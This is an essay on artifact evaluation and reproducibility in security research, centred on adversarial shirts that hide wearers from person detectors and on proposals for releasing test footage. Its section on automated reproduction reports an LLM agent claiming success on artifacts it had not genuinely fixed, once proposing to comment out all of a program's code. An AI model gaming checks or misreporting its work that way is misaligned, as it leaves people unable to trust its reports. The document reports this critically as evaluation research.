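- *Available:* the artifacts described in the paper are public and permanently archived. The committee does not check whether they work or are correct.
- *Functional:* the artifacts have adequate documentation, include the key components described in the paper, and run. They must contain the scripts and data needed for the experiments.
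- *Reproduced:* the committee used the artifacts to obtain the paper's main results, within an allowed tolerance.

The table shows how many artifacts earned each badge. The NDSS figures come from secartifacts' *Results* for 2026 and the corresponding page for 2025. secartifacts also lists the IEEE S&P results, and Olszewski and colleagues give those for USENIX Security.

| Conference | Submitted for evaluation | Available | Functional | Reproduced |
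|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2022 | 114 | 107 | 98 | 65 |
| NDSS 2025 | 63 | 61 | 59 | 45 |
| NDSS 2026 | 114 | 112 | 97 | 70 |
| IEEE S&P 2026 | not given | 56 | 46 | 37 |

An artifact can lack a badge because it failed the reproduction check or because its authors did not request one. At NDSS in 2025, authors requested the check for about 50 artifacts, of which 45 (90%) were reproduced, and did not request it for another 13. The share of evaluated artifacts that were reproduced fell from 71% to 61% the following year, which could mean that more of them failed or that fewer authors requested the check.

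None of the three definitions mentions footage of physical tests. A team could earn the first badge by listing its code and pattern file in the appendix and leaving out the video, unless a reviewer objected. The second badge requires the data for the experiments, but a committee might accept data from the digital test alone, since nobody can rerun a physical test, such as a walk down a hallway, on a computer.

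A committee has the best grounds for asking for data when it awards the third badge. If a paper's main result is that a shirt hid its wearer in 57% of filmed frames, the committee needs the video to obtain that figure, or at least the detector's output for each frame. But the committee decides which results are the main ones, and could accept the digital results alone. The ACM's definition of its own reproduced badge is even looser. *Towards a Unified Approach of Applied Replicability for Computer Security* points out that evaluators need to use the authors' artifacts only "in part", although the ACM's general definition of reproducibility has no such qualification.

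In 2026 USENIX also let authors seek its functional and reproduced badges for artifacts that were not public, with at least two committee members reviewing each one in confidence. A team that cannot publish its volunteers' faces could use this option. Readers would know that someone independent had recomputed the success rate from the recordings, although they still could not use the footage themselves.

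### Whether artifact evaluation works

Olszewski and colleagues tested whether authors shared code more often after USENIX Security introduced artifact evaluation in 2020. They randomly shuffled the yearly shares of papers with code across the years 10,000 times. In 6.8% of the shuffles, the difference was larger than in the real data (p = 0.068), so the observed difference was not statistically significant.

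The test was too weak to show that evaluation had no effect. It used data from only seven years before the change and three years after. It also covered four conferences, but only USENIX Security evaluated artifacts in those three years, so the other conferences would have diluted any effect. Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret, because sharing might have increased without the evaluation committees.

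Artifacts evaluated at USENIX Security appeared more likely to run than others, but there were too few for a statistical test. Olszewski and colleagues also followed the authors' instructions for 19 evaluated artifacts and agreed with the badges awarded to 15. For the other four, the problems were usually outdated software packages and files that the evaluation committee could open but the public could not.

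The 2025 follow-up by Olszewski and colleagues covers 2,009 papers from four smaller conferences between 2013 and 2023. ACSAC and WiSec began evaluating artifacts in 2017, while AsiaCCS and EuroS&P served as controls. Only 78 papers (3.9%) came with an artifact that was designed to reproduce the results and that the team could run.

At ACSAC, evaluated artifacts ran more often than unevaluated ones, by 7 to 54 percentage points (95% confidence interval). At WiSec the interval went from 18 points less often to 27 points more often, so evaluation may have made no difference. Olszewski and colleagues think the venues' procedures explain these different results. ACSAC's evaluators correspond with the authors for a month, and the authors can fix problems as they come up, whereas WiSec's evaluators test what they receive and report the outcome.

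That is plausible, and other conferences could copy ACSAC's procedure at little risk. But the evidence for it is weaker than the two results suggest. The midpoint of ACSAC's interval is 26 points higher than the midpoint of WiSec's, but the interval for that difference runs from about −7 to 59 points. WiSec also specializes in wireless and mobile security, where an artifact may need special equipment to run. And authors choose whether to apply for evaluation, and those with working code may be more likely to do so.

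Even the highest badge does not guarantee that outsiders can repeat the work. The team could run 67% of the artifacts with a reproduced badge at ACSAC and WiSec, some after minor edits. The main obstacles were unreleased datasets and the need for special hardware. One paper had all three badges, but its public files produced only supplementary figures.

Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026) found much the same in *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, when they tried to reuse 97 artifacts with that badge from ACSAC and PETS, a privacy conference. About 12% were impossible to find or lacked key components. Of the rest, 27% needed resources that are hard to get and 22% did not run within an hour. The team could reuse the remaining 43, or 44% of the original 97. Many of the failures are presumably temporary, since an hour is a short time to spend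 on unfamiliar software, but more time would not fix a missing dataset.

### What researchers have proposed

In their first study, Olszewski and colleagues asked authors to release their data in both raw and processed form, or to explain why they could not. USENIX now requires that explanation. Having both versions is useful for attack footage. In the 2017 stop-sign dispute, for example, the critics could not have tested a detector on images already cropped to the sign.

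They also want artifacts to specify which data is for training and which is for testing. Only 22% of the artifacts in their study did so, and only 17% included a trained model. For an adversarial shirt, this would be a list of the videos the team used to compute the pattern and the videos it used for testing. Such a list would have shown whether the T-shirt team trained on 30 videos or 40.

They also recommend that authors who collect data with unusual hardware publish the data itself, because others cannot easily collect it again. The same reasoning supports releasing test footage of a custom shirt.

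For attacks on sensors, Shen and colleagues propose sharing circuit diagrams, circuit-board layouts, parts lists and detailed experimental procedures. Their example is an attack that feeds false points to a laser scanner. Its designers published these details on a website, and another group reproduced the device and built on it. This is good evidence that releasing hardware details can work, though the misuse argument is also strongest for this kind of material.

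Shen and colleagues' second proposal carries less risk. Many teams write software that imitates the effect of their device, such as the flare from a light beam aimed at a camera or the blur from sound that shakes its stabilizer. If a team has checked this software against physical tests, others can use it without building the device. But they have to trust that check unless they have the recordings needed to repeat it.

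In their survey of face recognition, Wang and colleagues propose standard physical environments and protocols, in the laboratory and outside it, along with public datasets recorded under those conditions. For new attacks, a protocol would help more than a dataset. If two teams filmed their adversarial shirts at the same distances, in the same light and with the same poses, readers would not need to make most of the adjustments they now have to guess at.

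A standard test also gives designers a reason to optimize for it, as Hamon and Junklewitz suspected of GRAPHITE. Organizers could reduce this problem by changing a few of the test conditions every year.

In *Area is all you need*, Niederhut instead wants researchers to deliberately vary the resolution, background, distance and color of the object, and endorses an earlier call for more diverse settings and participants. He admits that his own tests relied on colleagues. The two proposals are compatible if the protocol specifies a range of conditions, but a team with a small budget may have to choose between a comparable test and a broad one.

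Niederhut does not call for the release of pattern files or footage, although his trouble with copied patterns would be a good reason to do so. He also makes no proposal about selected frames or full demonstrations. Olszewski and colleagues, Shen and colleagues, and the face-recognition survey do not ask for uncut video. There is therefore little support in the literature for releasing it, so the case has to rest on the general arguments for sharing data and on what full recordings can reveal about failures, editing and the order of events.

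The detector's boxes and scores for every frame would partly substitute for the full recording, but they cannot show, for example, whether the wearer was walking normally.

### A release package for one shirt

Suppose a team has designed an adversarial shirt and films six volunteers, each in four places, for 30 seconds at a time. It repeats every walk with an ordinary shirt and with a shirt that has a random pattern. That makes 72 videos, or 36 minutes of footage. The following package would put most of the proposals into practice:

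| Item | What the team would include | What others could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Printable pattern | Original image file, printed size, position on the shirt | Print the same design |
| Print details | Printer, ink, fabric, photographs of a printed color chart | Measure how a new shirt differs from the original |
| Full recordings | Every take at original resolution, from before the wearer comes into view until after the wearer leaves | Find the failures, check the labels, run another detector |
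| Control recordings | The same walks in the two other shirts | Subtract the detector's ordinary misses |
| Camera details | Model, lens, frame rate, height, distances, compression | Film a comparable test |
| Sampling rule | For example, every 15th frame, starting with the first | Check that nobody chose the frames by eye |
| Per-frame outputs | All boxes with a score above 0.01, plus the wearer's true position | Apply other thresholds and overlap rules |
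| Model version | Trained model file, software versions, settings | Rule out a difference between detectors |

The low cutoff for the scores matters because if the team saved only the boxes above its own threshold of 0.5, others could raise the threshold but not lower it. Even with 20 boxes per frame, the outputs for all 64,800 frames would take up less than 100 MB.

The sampling rule is easy to test once the outputs for every frame are public. Each video has 900 frames, so the rule selects 60 per video and 1,440 in total for the adversarial shirt. Suppose the team reports a success rate of 72%. Anyone can apply the same rule starting with the second frame, the third, and so on up to the fifteenth, which gives 14 more success rates. If these lie between 70% and 73%, the published figure is typical, but if they lie between 58% and 61%, the team almost certainly did not follow its own rule.

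A log of every take, including the abandoned ones, would make it harder for a team to release only its best videos. Phones and cameras usually number their files in order, so keeping the original file names would show where files are missing. A determined cheat could get around both measures, but most selection is probably casual, and a log would discourage that.

Under the USENIX rules, the team could put the pattern, outputs, labels, code and technical details in a public archive. If the volunteers had not agreed to publication, the team could put the recordings in a restricted archive, and the reviewers would see them in confidence. The team could also restrict the pattern file if the pattern fooled a product in use.

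A later team that reuses only part of the package should state which part. *Towards a Unified Approach of Applied Replicability for Computer Security* classifies follow-up studies by the original materials available to them. Under this scheme, a test with the original pattern, a new print and a new detector would have a different label from one with a new pattern and the original detector. Readers would then be less likely to treat either test as a simple success or failure.

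### Automated reproduction

Checking artifacts by hand is slow. The first study by Olszewski and colleagues took about eight person-years for 744 papers, and conference committees rely on volunteers. Language models could take over part of the work. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) tested a system meant to do this.

The system has three stages. A model first reads the paper and the instructions and estimates whether the code will run. An agent then installs the software in an isolated environment, reads the error messages and tries to fix the problems. Finally, a model checks the paper for common mistakes in method, such as testing only in a laboratory.

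Heye and colleagues compared the first two stages with the earlier results by Olszewski and colleagues. For 126 papers, the system was right 72% of the time about whether the code would run without much effort. Only 26% of the artifacts ran in the original study, so a program that labeled every artifact broken would have been right 74% of the time. The first stage rejected only 6 of 130 papers, and 3 of those had working code.

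The agent's practical help is a better measure. Working alone on 311 artifacts, it got 23 of the 82 runnable ones to work (28%), which would have saved volunteers some tedious work. It also reported success on 46 that had not run without changes in the original study. Some of these may be real repairs, but the agent's reports are not enough to establish that. In one trial, it proposed making a program run by commenting out all of its code. An automated check therefore has to compare the output with the published result.

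The agent used GPT-4o mini, a small model that current models far surpass, so the experiment would probably go much better today. Heye and colleagues also gave the agent no graphical desktop, which is easy to add, and no special hardware.

Better agents will not recover missing footage, however. An agent can replace a lost script because the paper describes what the script should do, and any program that does it will work. A recording of a shirt test contains facts that appear nowhere else, such as how the cloth folded and when the wearer turned. Many different sequences of frames are consistent with a success rate of 57%, and the paper doesn't identify the right one. An agent could generate a realistic video of someone in the shirt, but the detector's misses would then depend on the video generator and would not be evidence about the original test. If people or robots film the shirt again,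 they produce a replication, and a failure would be hard to interpret.

Cheap agents make released footage more valuable. Given the 72 videos and their labels, an agent could recompute the success rate under every common rule, look for labeling mistakes and try a dozen new detectors. This will remain possible only if someone keeps the files and software working. In *Living Artifacts*, Mirkovic and Balenson (2026) propose artifacts that others can readily deploy on public research infrastructure, so that several teams can build on the same material. For an adversarial shirt, such an artifact could include the recordings and the scoring code, so that anyone could test a new detector on the original footage.
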